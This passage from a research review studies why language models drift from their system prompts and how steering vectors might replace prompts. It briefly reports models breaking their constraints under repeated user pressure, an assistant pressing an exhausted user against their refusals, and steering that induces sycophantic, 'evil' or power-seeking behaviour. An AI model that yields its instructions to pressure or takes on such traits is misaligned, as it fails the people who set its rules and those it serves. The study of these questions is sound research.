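Xiang tracks the effect inside the model and over longer texts by measuring the prompt-induced shift, which is the difference between the residual streams under two prompts at the same position in the same text. The prompts are sentences of about 30 tokens. There are 100 pairs of each of four kinds: sentences that differ in a single word, paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and unrelated sentences. Xiang puts each prompt before eight Wikipedia passages and averages the shift over them, so the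 main results describe the part that doesn't depend on the text.

The shift falls roughly as a power of the number of tokens t since the prompt:

shift ∝ t^(−α)

If α is 1, the shift halves whenever t doubles, as the prompt's share of attention does in a long context when all tokens get equal weight. In trained models, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, each doubling removes about a third of the shift. Going from 16 to 1,024 tokens takes six doublings, which shrinks the shift by a factor of 64^0.6, or about twelve.

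The table gives α in the first layer and in the last layer measured, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair. The final column applies the last layer's α to the same range of 16 to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | α, first layer | α, last layer | Shift shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, untrained | 160 million | 0.73 | 0.36 | 4.5 |
| Pythia, trained | 160 million | 0.97 | 0.66 | 16 |
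| Pythia, untrained | 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Pythia, trained | 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.58 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 0.5 billion | 0.63 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, trained | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.58 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, trained | 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.55 | 10 |

The shift fades even in untrained models, whose weights are still random, so the decline isn't simply learned from training text. Surprisingly, it fades faster in trained models.

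How much the prompts differ has little effect on the rate of decay. In the last layer of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, α is 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differ in one word. The unrelated pair starts with a larger shift but loses nearly the same fraction of it. If system prompts behave the same way, a forceful instruction would start with more influence than a mild one but lose it at about the same rate.

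Some of the decline occurs because, in the deeper layers of trained models, the shift points in somewhat different directions for different passages, so part of it cancels out in the average. The size of the shift in a single passage falls more slowly. In layers 6 to 11 of the small Pythia model, α is 0.52 to 0.57 for the size, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the common part.

### The theorem and its limits

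Xiang also proves an upper limit on the shift. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the shift after t tokens is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on P or t. In the usual shorthand, this is O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t). For large enough t, the division by t outweighs the logarithms, so the limit goes to zero.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, the text after the prompt is still identical in both runs, so a difference can only come from attention to the prompt. The dilution lemma limits this difference to a constant times P/t. In the second layer, tokens can also attend to earlier text that now differs slightly between the runs, which adds the average of the earlier shifts. The limits on those shifts are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/t, and their average is about (ln t)/t. At 1,000 tokens that is 0.007, compared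 with 0.001 for 1/t alone. Each further layer averages the shifts of the layer below and can add another factor of ln t, so L layers add at most L − 1 factors.

The theorem applies to models that normalize the input to each attention and MLP step and use ordinary softmax over the whole context. It also assumes that the vectors entering the normalization steps never get close to zero, since dividing by a tiny length would magnify small differences. Xiang checked this assumption on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, and it held everywhere, though only narrowly in the first layer of the smaller Qwen model.

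For trained models, the limit is too high to be useful at the lengths Xiang measured. The constant C contains exp(Δ), which also appears in the ceiling on attention shares. In the untrained 160-million-parameter Pythia, Δ is typically about 2. After training, it is 17 or 18 in layers 1 to 3 and far larger in the deep layers. With Δ = 17 and a 30-token prompt, the ceiling only begins to matter after about 700 million tokens. Pythia's context window holds 2,048.

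Even if C and P were both 1, the logarithms alone would put the limit for a 12-layer model at about 10¹¹ at 1,024 tokens, and it would not drop below 1 until roughly 10¹⁹ tokens. The theorem therefore can't predict or rule out an α of 0.6. Xiang has a simplified model that closely reproduces the curves of untrained Pythia, but no equivalent for trained networks.

The theorem also covers only the prompt's effect on the next token when the text so far is the same. Small effects could still add up over many tokens. When a model writes freely, the text itself preserves some of what the prompt asked for. After 512 freely generated tokens, a simple classifier could use a short stretch of the output to tell which of two languages the prompt had been in, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia. It could no longer detect a changed word in the prompt or a paraphrase of it.

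### The direct path and relay

A late token can attend to the prompt itself, which Xiang calls the direct path, or to tokens in between that already carry some of the prompt's content, which Xiang calls relay. Relay can only start in the second layer, because the tokens in between don't carry any of the prompt's content when they enter the first.

Relay explains why the shift can fade more slowly than the prompt's attention share. As the text grows, more tokens carry some trace of the prompt, and attention to any of them passes it on. Xiang separated relay from direct attention to the prompt in the 160-million-parameter Pythia by splitting each head's output into the part from prompt tokens and the part from later tokens. In the untrained model, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared shift remaining beyond the first layer at around 1,000 tokens. In the deepest layers, the relayed part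 hardly declined, while the direct part had an α of about 0.7.

Early in training, between about 0.3 and 1 billion tokens, relay starts to fade faster and α in the deeper layers jumps from about 0.4 to nearly 0.7. Attention sinks can't have caused this change because they formed later. The first token's share of attention was still at or below 0.3% at 2 billion training tokens.

In the fully trained model, the two paths partly cancel. From layer 6 on, the direct part has an α of about 0.4 and the relay part about 0.2, but their sum falls faster than either, at about 0.6. This can happen when the parts point in opposing directions. Suppose the direct part shrinks from 10 to 6 while the relay part goes from −5 to −4.5. The parts lose 40% and 10%, but their sum drops from 5 to 1.5, a loss of 70%. It therefore makes little sense to assign each path a percentage of the fading in trained models.

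These results show that raw attention weights can mislead, because the prompt's share of attention leaves out relay, and sinks can increase that share without adding information about the instruction. In Xiang's tests, the weight on the prompt predicted how fast the shift faded only during a short phase of training, around 1 to 2 billion tokens. Before that, the weight didn't capture relay, and afterwards it mostly reflected sinks.

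Li and colleagues found the steps in the attention share of a single head. They calculate this share by summing attention from the first token onward, and the first token is where an attention sink would normally be. The prompt's actual influence on the replies could have followed a smoother curve or a different one altogether.

### Steps or a smooth decline

Li et al. and Xiang agree that the prompt competes with a growing amount of text. But in LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention falls in steps that match the turns of the conversation, while the shift in Xiang's models declines fairly smoothly. Dilution alone predicts a smooth decline, so it doesn't explain the flat stretches between the steps.

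The two experiments are too different to contradict each other. Xiang's passages come from an encyclopedia and have no turns, so they couldn't have produced steps at the turns. Xiang's largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as LLaMA2-7B, and none of the models in these measurements was trained as a chatbot. Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue might lose its system prompt at a different rate.

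Some of Xiang's results depart from simple dilution. In the first layer of the smaller Qwen model, attention to the prompt falls as 1/t on average but swings about 30% above and below that curve. Xiang suspects that the model's position encoding causes the swings. They could produce a flat stretch in a single head, but they depend on distance, and there is no obvious reason for them to line up with the turns.

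The content of the text also affects how fast the shift fades. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, the shift faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained Pythia. One possible reason is that coherent text gives the heads more relevant tokens to attend to, which draws weight away from the prompt. A new user message might do the same, since it usually contains what the model needs for its next reply. That would explain the drops between replies, though neither experiment tests it. Researchers could test it by measuring the prompt-induced shift in a chat model across a conversation with real turns.

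Neither account fits some newer models. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a context window of a million tokens, in which 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention instead of softmax. These layers store the context in a fixed-size memory instead of keeping a separate key and value for every token, and a learned forget gate controls how quickly the old contents fade. A system prompt can still lose influence in such a layer, but the rate depends on the gate and on what the model writes into the memory, not on how many tokens share the attention.

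## Does attention dilution cause the drift?

As a conversation grows, the system prompt's share of attention falls and the replies follow the prompt less closely. Li and colleagues measured both declines, and they acknowledge that this shows only a correlation. Other things also build up over a conversation, such as earlier replies the model can copy and competing material, and any of these could cause the drift instead. The two measurements also came from different models, with attention measured in LLaMA2-7B and drift in LLaMA2-chat-70B.

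The drift could even cause the drop in attention, rather than result from it. Once a chatbot told to "Always reply in French" has slipped into English, the queries of its new tokens may match those words less well, which would reduce attention to the prompt.

A better test changes only the amount of attention on the system prompt. If dilution causes the drift, increasing that attention late in a conversation should restore the prompted behavior.

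### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues designed a method for this, split-softmax. In every attention head, it raises the prompt's share π(t) to a power k between 0 and 1 and rescales the weights to match:

a′ₜⱼ = aₜⱼ · π(t)ᵏ / π(t), for tokens in the prompt

a′ₜⱼ = aₜⱼ · (1 − π(t)ᵏ) / (1 − π(t)), for all other tokens

The prompt's share of attention changes from π(t) to π(t)ᵏ, and the attention weights still add up to one. Setting k = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a smaller k gives the prompt a larger share.

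Take k = 0.5, which is a square root. A share of 0.16 becomes 0.4, so each prompt token gets 2.5 times its former weight and every other token about 0.7 times. If the share later falls to 0.04, the method raises it to 0.2, which is five times as much. A fourfold decline has become a twofold one, so split-softmax slows dilution without stopping it. (Leins and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing the prompt a minimum share, but the formula has no floor.)

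Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other remedies. One is to repeat the system prompt before user messages, with a probability that sets the strength. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log p̂ = log p₀ + g · (log p₁ − log p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the next token with the prompt, and p₀ is the probability without it. Setting g = 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger g strengthens the prompt's effect.

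All three methods make the model worse at other things when applied too strongly. The researchers therefore compared them at settings that caused the same drop in performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test whose questions they inserted partway through a conversation. They ran LLaMA2-chat-70B through eight-round conversations, using 20 ordered pairs drawn from five system prompts.

Averaged over the conversation, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the other methods did for the same loss on MMLU. It did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later.

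The failure of classifier-free guidance is consistent with the prompt losing influence. The method multiplies the difference between p₁ and p₀, so the same g has less effect as they become more alike. This would happen whatever made them alike, so the failure doesn't show that attention dilution is the cause.

Repeating the system prompt counteracts dilution without editing the attention weights. If every token received equal attention and a 200-token prompt came before each 400 tokens of new conversation, the copies would together receive about a third of the attention at any length. But the success of repetition late in a conversation doesn't show that dilution causes the drift, because repetition also places a copy right next to the reply, which could help even if dilution had done no harm.

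### Restating a persona

Leins and colleagues tested repetition on newer models, in the conversations where a simulated student with ADHD talks about the school day. They repeated the complete persona prompt after rounds 4, 8 and 12, in a message kept in context only for the next reply. After the first few rounds, the symptom score declined 35% more slowly than in conversations without intervention. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt slowed the decline by 22%.

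If lost attention were the whole problem, a full copy of the persona right before the reply should bring back most of the symptoms. In rounds 13 and 14, just after the last copy, the average score was 13.2, compared with 7.6 without intervention and 26.3 at the start. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copy was in context for only one of the two replies that the judges rated together. But 13.2 is still below the midpoint between 7.6 and 26.3, which is about 17.

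A more specific instruction worked much better, cutting the rate of decline by 87%. When a conversation's score had moved far enough from its starting value, a separate monitor model compared the 18 symptom ratings with those from the start. It then wrote two to four sentences about which symptoms the student should show more or less of in the current situation.

Leins and colleagues suggest that drift may be partly a failure to enact the persona, as well as a failure to retain it. The model could have the description available and still not infer what it implies for a chat about homework. The evidence is limited because the monitor used the same 18 items the judges scored, so it may have raised the questionnaire score without making the character more faithful in other ways.

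### Boosting attention as the text grows

Xiang tests dilution inside the model, using the prompt-induced shift. While the model reads a fixed text, the experiment adds a term to the attention score of every prompt token except the first:

s · ln(n / P)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s is the strength. The term grows with the logarithm of the length because adding to a score before softmax multiplies the token's weight. At s = 1, each prompt token's exponentiated score is n/P times as large. This cancels dilution in a head that would otherwise weight all tokens equally, and the prompt's share would stay near a half in a long text. At s = 0.5, a 30-token prompt in a 1,000-token context would get about 15% of that head's attention, compared with 3% without the boost.

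In the untrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the full boost nearly removed the decay, lowering the exponent α in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so between 16 and 1,024 tokens the shift would shrink by a factor of about 3 instead of 15.

Xiang also fitted a separate strength for each head, chosen to keep the head's attention to a typical prompt token from falling. With this version, α in the trained model was slightly below zero in every layer measured, so the shift grew a little as the text went on.

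A boost this strong might flatten the curve just by disrupting the network. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to a placebo, the equally long stretch of text right after the prompt. The table shows α in layer 11 of the trained model and the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity, prompt boosted | α, placebo boosted | Perplexity, placebo boosted |
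|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | no change | 0.65 | no change |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

In this layer the placebo did much less than the boost on the prompt, even though it also made the model's predictions worse. The contrast is weaker in layer 6, where the full boost on the prompt lowered α from 0.56 to 0.11 and the placebo lowered it to 0.34, about half as much. This is probably because the text right after the prompt already carries some of the prompt's content, so boosting that text relays some of it.

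A preliminary run also supports the causal claim. At three points early in training, Xiang compared how fast the shift and attention to the prompt still declined under the boost. The exponents nearly matched. For example, where attention fell with an exponent of 0.26, the shift faded with exponents of 0.23 to 0.28.

The increases in perplexity limit what the experiment shows about normal operation. The version fitted to each head raised perplexity by 140% to 376%, so that network no longer worked much like the original. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks, since the fading disappears without it. Dilution may also be sufficient, since the shift also fades in untrained models, where attention is nearly uniform.

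Part of the increase in perplexity comes from the choice of text. The encyclopedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so extra attention to the prompt could only distract the model. In another preliminary run, which used text generated from the prompt, the full boost raised perplexity by 8.3%. Trained models lose the shift faster than untrained ones, perhaps partly because they have learned to ignore an irrelevant opening. A system prompt stays relevant for the whole conversation, so a chat model might keep more of the shift.

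### Boosting attention to "answer only in French"

Xiang tested whether the boost changes behavior in chat versions of Qwen2.5 with the system prompt "answer only in French". In the first test, the models wrote single replies of 2,048 tokens. The 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote 31% of its replies entirely in French, and a boost of s = 0.5 raised this to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. These figures don't separate replies that switched to another language midway from replies that were never in French, so some of the gain may be unrelated to drift.

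The boost also made the larger model talk about its instruction more often. It did so in the second half of 56% to 69% of outputs, compared with 19% without the boost. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

The second test was closer to a real conversation. Over eight rounds, a user wrote in English and kept asking the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the next chapter of a story. The model could end its replies naturally. Xiang ran 32 conversations in each of five conditions, including constant boosts with the same average strength as the growing ones.

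| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French share, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 32 (78%) | 81–87% (all rounds after the first) |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 90% |
| Constant, same average | 27 of 32 (84%) | 94% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 29 of 32 (91%) | 96% |
| Constant, same average | 28 of 32 (88%) | 94% |

Results were better with each of the four boosts than without one, but the differences are small. The best condition had only four more all-French conversations than the condition without a boost, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Xiang therefore calls the results trends. With the boosts, the model talked about the instruction more mainly in its first reply, especially with the constant boost, and no more than usual in late replies.

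A constant attention boost and one that grows with the text gave similar results. If dilution causes the drift, one might expect the growing boost to work better, because a constant boost adds a fixed score advantage, which delays dilution but doesn't stop it. Xiang attributes the benefit to the extra attention, whether the boost is constant or growing.

The test could hardly have distinguished the growing boost from a constant one, though. For a 30-token prompt and s = 0.25, the growing boost multiplies the prompt's weights by about 1.8 at 300 tokens and 3.2 at 3,000. A constant boost would multiply them by the same factor at both lengths, somewhere between those two values. Telling the two boosts apart would take many more conversations of much greater length.

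### How the text preserves an instruction

Extra attention to the system prompt could reduce drift even if attention dilution didn't cause it. Turning up a radio makes it easier to hear, whether the signal has weakened or the room has become noisier. Rival explanations therefore need their own evidence. The best supported is that the model imitates its earlier replies, as in Robinette and colleagues' scripted conversations.

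Xiang's free-generation experiment shows how generated text can preserve an instruction. The prompt's language was still detectable in the text after 512 tokens, even though the shift caused by changing the language fades about as fast as the shift caused by changing one word. The language therefore persisted mainly through the generated text. The prompt makes the first few words likely to be in its language, and those words make more of the same language likely.

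The effect lasts only until the model switches by chance. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts for each scene changed language, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language. After a switch, the model tends to imitate the recent text and stay in the new language, and dilution could leave the prompt with too little influence to switch it back.

A prompt can also have less effect because the text has made it redundant. In the poem experiment by Marklová and colleagues, switching Llama-3.1-8B from the writing prompt to the rating prompt changed the probability of each token by 0.034 on average, while rewording the writing prompt changed it by 0.010. The probabilities under the writing and rating prompts had a correlation of about 0.98.

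After several lines, the poem itself shows its subject and style, so even a model that made perfect use of its prompt would make similar predictions under both prompts. Some of the decline in the prompt's effect over the course of the poem may be what we should expect from a good predictor. The untrained Pythia models avoid this problem because a network with random weights can't have learned what the text implies.

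*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's own wordy replies as the main source of noise. The paper distinguishes early errors that spread through later replies, instructions buried under redundant output, and a shift of focus to the current topic. Its system keeps lasting instructions as text at the front of the context and compresses each past reply into a few vectors. The system scored about one point higher than strong baselines on a ten-point scale. But compressing the replies both shortens the context and removes text the model could copy, so the gain could come from less dilution, less imitation, or both.

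### Competing content

Attention dilution depends on how much other text there is, but in Gamage's debugging sessions, the meaning of the added text mattered more than its length in both models he tested this way.

Psychologists study this kind of conflict with the Stroop task. A person sees color words in colored ink, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink color while ignoring the word. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to leading language models, which failed as the list of words grew longer. They conclude that transformer attention lacks executive control, the human ability to stay focused on a task despite distractions. Leins and colleagues cite this as a possible cause of persona drift, with the system prompt as the task and the conversation as the distraction.

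*Unable to Forget* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from memory tests, in which retrieval accuracy fell to near zero as interference increased. It describes attention as a filter that "cannot be strengthened or re-allocated on demand". This matches the arithmetic of dilution, since the prompt could keep its share of attention only if its attention scores kept rising relative to those of the other text. But the paper studies proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information, while instruction drift involves newer text weakening the effect of an older instruction.

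These failures may not come from the architecture. *CogBattery* (2026) tested many models on a text version of the Stroop task. The models' accuracy fell from 93% when the word and the color matched to 56% when they conflicted, while human accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. In conflicting trials, models answered with the word instead of the color 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. But among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, this gap was only about 9 percentage points, and it appeared in just four of them. If transformer attention inherently lacked executive control, greater model size shouldn't reduce the problem so much.

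Interference and dilution are also hard to separate in principle. A distracting token takes attention from the prompt by getting a high score, so it has the same effect on the softmax as many ordinary tokens. In Xiang's French conversations, every English message from the user both lengthened the context and gave the model a cue to answer in English.

### Trained defaults and user pressure

A model that stops following its system prompt often returns to its trained habits. Models given a persona slide back toward their default behavior, and Qwen drifted toward Chinese. A constant pull toward these habits is enough to cause drift if the system prompt's opposing influence weakens during the conversation. In that case, dilution could explain when the model drifts, and its trained habits would explain the direction.

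The reminder results from the ADHD experiment partly fit this explanation. A short reminder slowed drift significantly when the persona had strong symptoms but not when it had moderate ones. Leins and colleagues suggest that the agreeable manner that models learn in training may more easily replace subtler behavior, though they did not test this directly.

The effect of user pressure is harder to explain by attention dilution. The models Kruthof tested followed their constraints less closely after repeated requests for changes, but not after neutral rounds, and they could still restate the constraints they were breaking. A lack of attention to the brief is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Training that rewards agreement with the user is a more natural explanation.

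*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a feedback loop between the user and the model's own replies. In the main example, earlier messages suggest that an exhausted user's job depends on finishing a report, so the assistant keeps urging the user to finish it despite repeated refusals. Each reply leaves the model's guesses about the user in the context, where they shape the next reply. The account is purely conceptual and concerns drift from the user's latest message, but the same loop could make a model drift from its system prompt.

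### Hidden states and behavior

The evidence that attention dilution makes the shift in hidden states fade is good but narrow. When Xiang kept attention to the prompt from falling, the shift stopped fading or faded much more slowly. The experiment used a single model, with 160 million parameters and no chatbot training, and texts of about 1,000 tokens.

Extra attention to the system prompt probably helps a model follow it, at least for a few rounds, but the experiments don't show that lost attention caused the drift. Xiang measured the shift in base models and adherence in chat models, so neither result shows that restoring the shift restores the behavior. Kruthof's results make it unlikely that dilution explains every kind of drift, and the persona experiments suggest that having the instruction nearby in the context is not always enough.

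A more decisive experiment would raise the prompt's share of attention in a chat model to its first-round level, and no higher, and check whether first-round behavior returns. Scripted replies like those of Robinette and colleagues would give the model the same examples to copy in each condition. Researchers could then vary the attention and the earlier replies separately to measure how much of the drift each accounts for.

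A remedy can work even if we don't know whether dilution causes the drift. In the French conversations, the constant boost did about as well as the growing one, even though it wasn't designed to cancel dilution. That is mildly encouraging for constant activation offsets, which also have a fixed strength. But the boost still depends on the model's attention to the prompt, while an offset has to produce the prompt's effect itself.

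## How is a prompt turned into an activation offset?

To replace a system prompt, an offset has to change the residual stream in roughly the way the prompt would. Xiang used the shift a prompt causes there to measure how prompts fade. Averaging that shift over many positions gives an offset.

### The procedure

For the prompt "Always reply in French", the steps are:

1. Put the prompt before an ordinary question and have the model write a reply.
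2. Run the same question and reply through the model again without the prompt.
3. At one layer, subtract the residual stream of the run without the prompt from that of the run with it, at every position in the reply.
4. Repeat this for many questions and average the differences over all questions and positions.
5. Try the average as an offset at several layers and strengths, and keep the setting that gives the most French while the replies still make sense.
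6. Delete the prompt and add the offset at every position while the model generates.

If δᵢ is the difference at position i, and there are N positions in all, the offset is cv, where c is the chosen strength and

v = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ

Many methods skip step 2. They have the model write one reply with the prompt and another without it, then take the difference between the two replies' average activations. In the French example, one reply is in French and the other is in English, so the vector also reflects what the model computes when it reads French. The vector may steer well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

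*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) used this shortcut to turn system prompts for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer and a cashier, into vectors. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 90 questions under each role prompt and under their default prompt. Only 15 of the questions concerned the role's own field, which helped separate the occupation from its subject matter. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it expressed the role, and the researchers discarded answers below 2.

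They chose the layers and the strength on separate questions, picking the strength that gave the most successful answers while keeping average coherence above a minimum. For Qwen, they chose layers 19 to 21 and a vector about 0.3 times as long as a typical activation in those layers. With the vector and no role prompt, 32% of Qwen's answers were coherent and fully in role, compared with 9% without the vector. A random vector of the same length made no clear difference. Llama's vectors were just as reproducible but hardly changed its answers, and the researchers could not establish why.

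Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six roles, which can't represent any particular job. Part of this common component may come from the comparison prompt, Qwen's default, which states the model's identity. The role prompt replaces that line, so the vector may partly encode the line's absence. When the researchers removed the common component, the rest of the vector still produced most of the improvement.

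### When is a constant offset exact?

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte) gives two conditions under which a constant offset reproduces a prompt's effect at a given layer. The shifts the prompt causes in the activations must all lie along one direction and have the same size at every position.

If all shifts lie along one direction z, a vector of length 1, then

δᵢ = cᵢz

where the number cᵢ can differ between positions. If the shifts also have equal size, every cᵢ is either c or −c. As long as the signs agree too, δᵢ = cz everywhere, and adding cz to the stream gives exactly the activations that the prompt would have given.

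Even if an offset matches the prompt's effect at one layer, the activations may differ at the next, because later layers can attend to the prompt's tokens only when the prompt is in the context. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that a single-layer offset is therefore an exact replacement only if later layers take nothing more from the prompt.

Averaging discards information when the conditions fail, as a toy example shows. Suppose a prompt asks for replies in French that begin formally and end casually. Suppose also that the residual stream has only two dimensions, one for French and one for formality, and that the reply has three tokens.

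| Token | Shift from the prompt | Averaged offset | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Second | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Third | (1, −3) | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) |

The offset keeps the shift toward French but applies it equally at every token. The effect of the formality instruction disappears because +3 and −3 cancel, even though it made up most of the shift at two of the three tokens.

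The squared lengths of the errors add up to 24. With no offset, the error at each token would be the whole shift, and the squared lengths would add up to 36, so using the average shift as the offset removes a third of the squared error. No other constant vector would do better, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared errors. Doubling the offset to (4, 0) would push harder toward French, but it would bring the total squared error back to 36.

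Real prompts do not meet the equal-size condition. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that encourages sycophancy shifts some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Heyman and Vandeputte found similar patterns for other traits and models. They also measured how close different offsets brought the activations to those produced by the prompt. At the layer where they added a single-layer offset, the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were, as with an overly strong offset in the toy example. In later layers, the steered activations were closer than the unsteered ones, which suggests that the model partly corrects a poorly distributed offset.

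Their own method relaxes the equal-size condition by calculating a separate strength for each token from its current activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

Training sets the vector w, the number b and the direction z, and the user sets the overall strength α. The method still assumes a single direction, which seems to be wrong for some instructions. For several kinds of formatting rule, training hardly brought the activations closer to those produced by a prompt. The method also treats each kind of rule as a single attribute, so one vector can't distinguish "Include two sections" from a request for three.

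### Why an offset might not fade

The offset cv should persist because it doesn't compete for attention. It has the same size at token 10,000 as at token 100. Over that distance, a prompt's shift would shrink to about a sixteenth of its size, given the exponent of about 0.6 that Xiang measured in trained models.

A shift that shrinks with distance also violates the equal-size condition, so an exact copy of the prompt's effect would fade as the prompt does. A constant offset can last only because it differs from the prompt's effect late in a conversation. Researchers usually build the offset from short replies, where the prompt's effect is still strong, and apply it at that strength throughout. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, used replies of at most 1,000 tokens for extraction.

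An offset applied at one token can also influence later tokens through attention, because the layers above the offset compute keys and values from the altered residual stream. Every reply adds more steered tokens, while the system prompt stays the same length. If the model wrote half of the conversation, an attention head that weighted all tokens equally would give about half its attention to steered tokens, however long the conversation was.

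### Why its effect can still change

The same vector can have different effects at different positions. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, so an offset changes the step's input less when the stream is longer. Some methods correct for this. For example, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the offset by the length of the current activation, which keeps its relative size constant. But this doesn't control how later layers respond to the offset.

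Other text in the context can also weaken an offset's effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) made a vector from the average difference in activations with and without an instruction to put the whole reply in quotation marks, then tested it while Llama-3.1-8B looked for facts hidden in long texts. With the vector added to the attention queries, compliance with the quotation rule fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens of context to 36.4% at 16,000. With a vector added to the input of the attention layers instead, it fell from 89.6% to 65.8%.

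The vectors did not shrink in this test. However, a vector added to a query works only by changing how attention is divided among tokens, so dilution may weaken it more than it would weaken an offset in the residual stream. The experiment also tested only one model and one formatting rule.

Rereading can help an offset last, but it can also make it too strong. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that changes made at every step accumulate across layers and tokens, so even small ones can lead to "oversteering". *VERS* (2026) cites recent work in which steering every token made the output incoherent after a few rounds. But Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not see such a buildup in their conversations. Reusing the stored keys and values from steered answers made no clear difference to how quickly the role faded.

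An offset can also become unsuitable as the text changes. According to *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a fixed vector is brittle in medical reports because the model keeps adding it even once the report differs from the examples used in training. The paper replaces the fixed vector with a small network that computes a new offset from the current activation at each step.

### Persona vectors

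Chen and colleagues (2025) built an automated pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a character trait, such as sycophancy, into what they call a persona vector.

As Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, the pipeline generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 40 questions, 20 for building the vector and 20 for testing it. Combining each instruction with each of the first 20 questions gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite. The model answers each prompt ten times, which produces 1,000 replies for each set.

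A judge model then scores the replies. The pipeline discards incoherent ones and those that don't match their instruction, such as a frank reply to a prompt asking for flattery. The persona vector is a difference in means over the tokens of the remaining replies:

v = mean h(replies with the trait) − mean h(replies with its opposite)

Other researchers have adapted this method. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of the vector, using activations averaged over the prompt's tokens, averaged over the reply's tokens, or taken from the last prompt token alone, and adds the vector halfway through the model's layers. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* tests many layers at a fixed strength and picks the layer that produces the strongest trait while keeping coherence at 50 or more out of 100. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026)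 applies the method to 53 traits.

Comparing opposite prompts cancels what they share, such as the effect of being given a persona. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, whose own role vectors barely worked, suggest this as one possible reason Chen and colleagues could steer Llama-3.1-8B. But the resulting vector runs from one extreme to the other rather than from the model's ordinary behavior to one extreme, so adding it at full strength may not match the effect of a prompt that encourages the trait.

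Heyman and Vandeputte ran Chen and colleagues' code on three models and scored how "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" the replies were, from 0 to 100. When they set the steering strength so that coherence was 80 out of 100, the average trait score was 46 for Llama-3.2-3B, 50 for Llama-3.1-8B and 75 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they required steered replies to be as coherent as prompted ones, the scores were 29, 30 and 35. Much of the steering effect therefore came at strengths that made replies less coherent than prompting did.

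The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using a negative strength to counteract unwanted traits that a model picks up from further training.

Difference-in-means vectors can also damage unrelated abilities. Luo and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to encourage behaviors such as seeking power. The power-seeking score rose from 1.83 to 2.49 on a four-point scale, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, averaged 14% with the vectors and 75% without them. This is a severe test, because they chose the strength that steered best and steered every layer, whereas the persona pipeline normally steers only one.

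### Vectors by optimization

A researcher can also start from an arbitrary vector and improve it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. This requires a measure of how well the vector replaces the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compare two measures. One is the squared difference from the activations under the prompt, summed over the steered layer and every later one:

error(v) = Σ over layers and positions of ‖h(prompt) − h(offset)‖²

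The other option is to train the offset to raise the probability that the steered model assigns to the replies the prompt produced, without requiring the activations to match.

The averaged vector is the constant vector that best matches the shifts at a single layer, but optimization also accounts for the vector's effect on later layers. The table shows trait scores at a coherence of 80, averaged over the same three traits. All the offsets are constant across positions.

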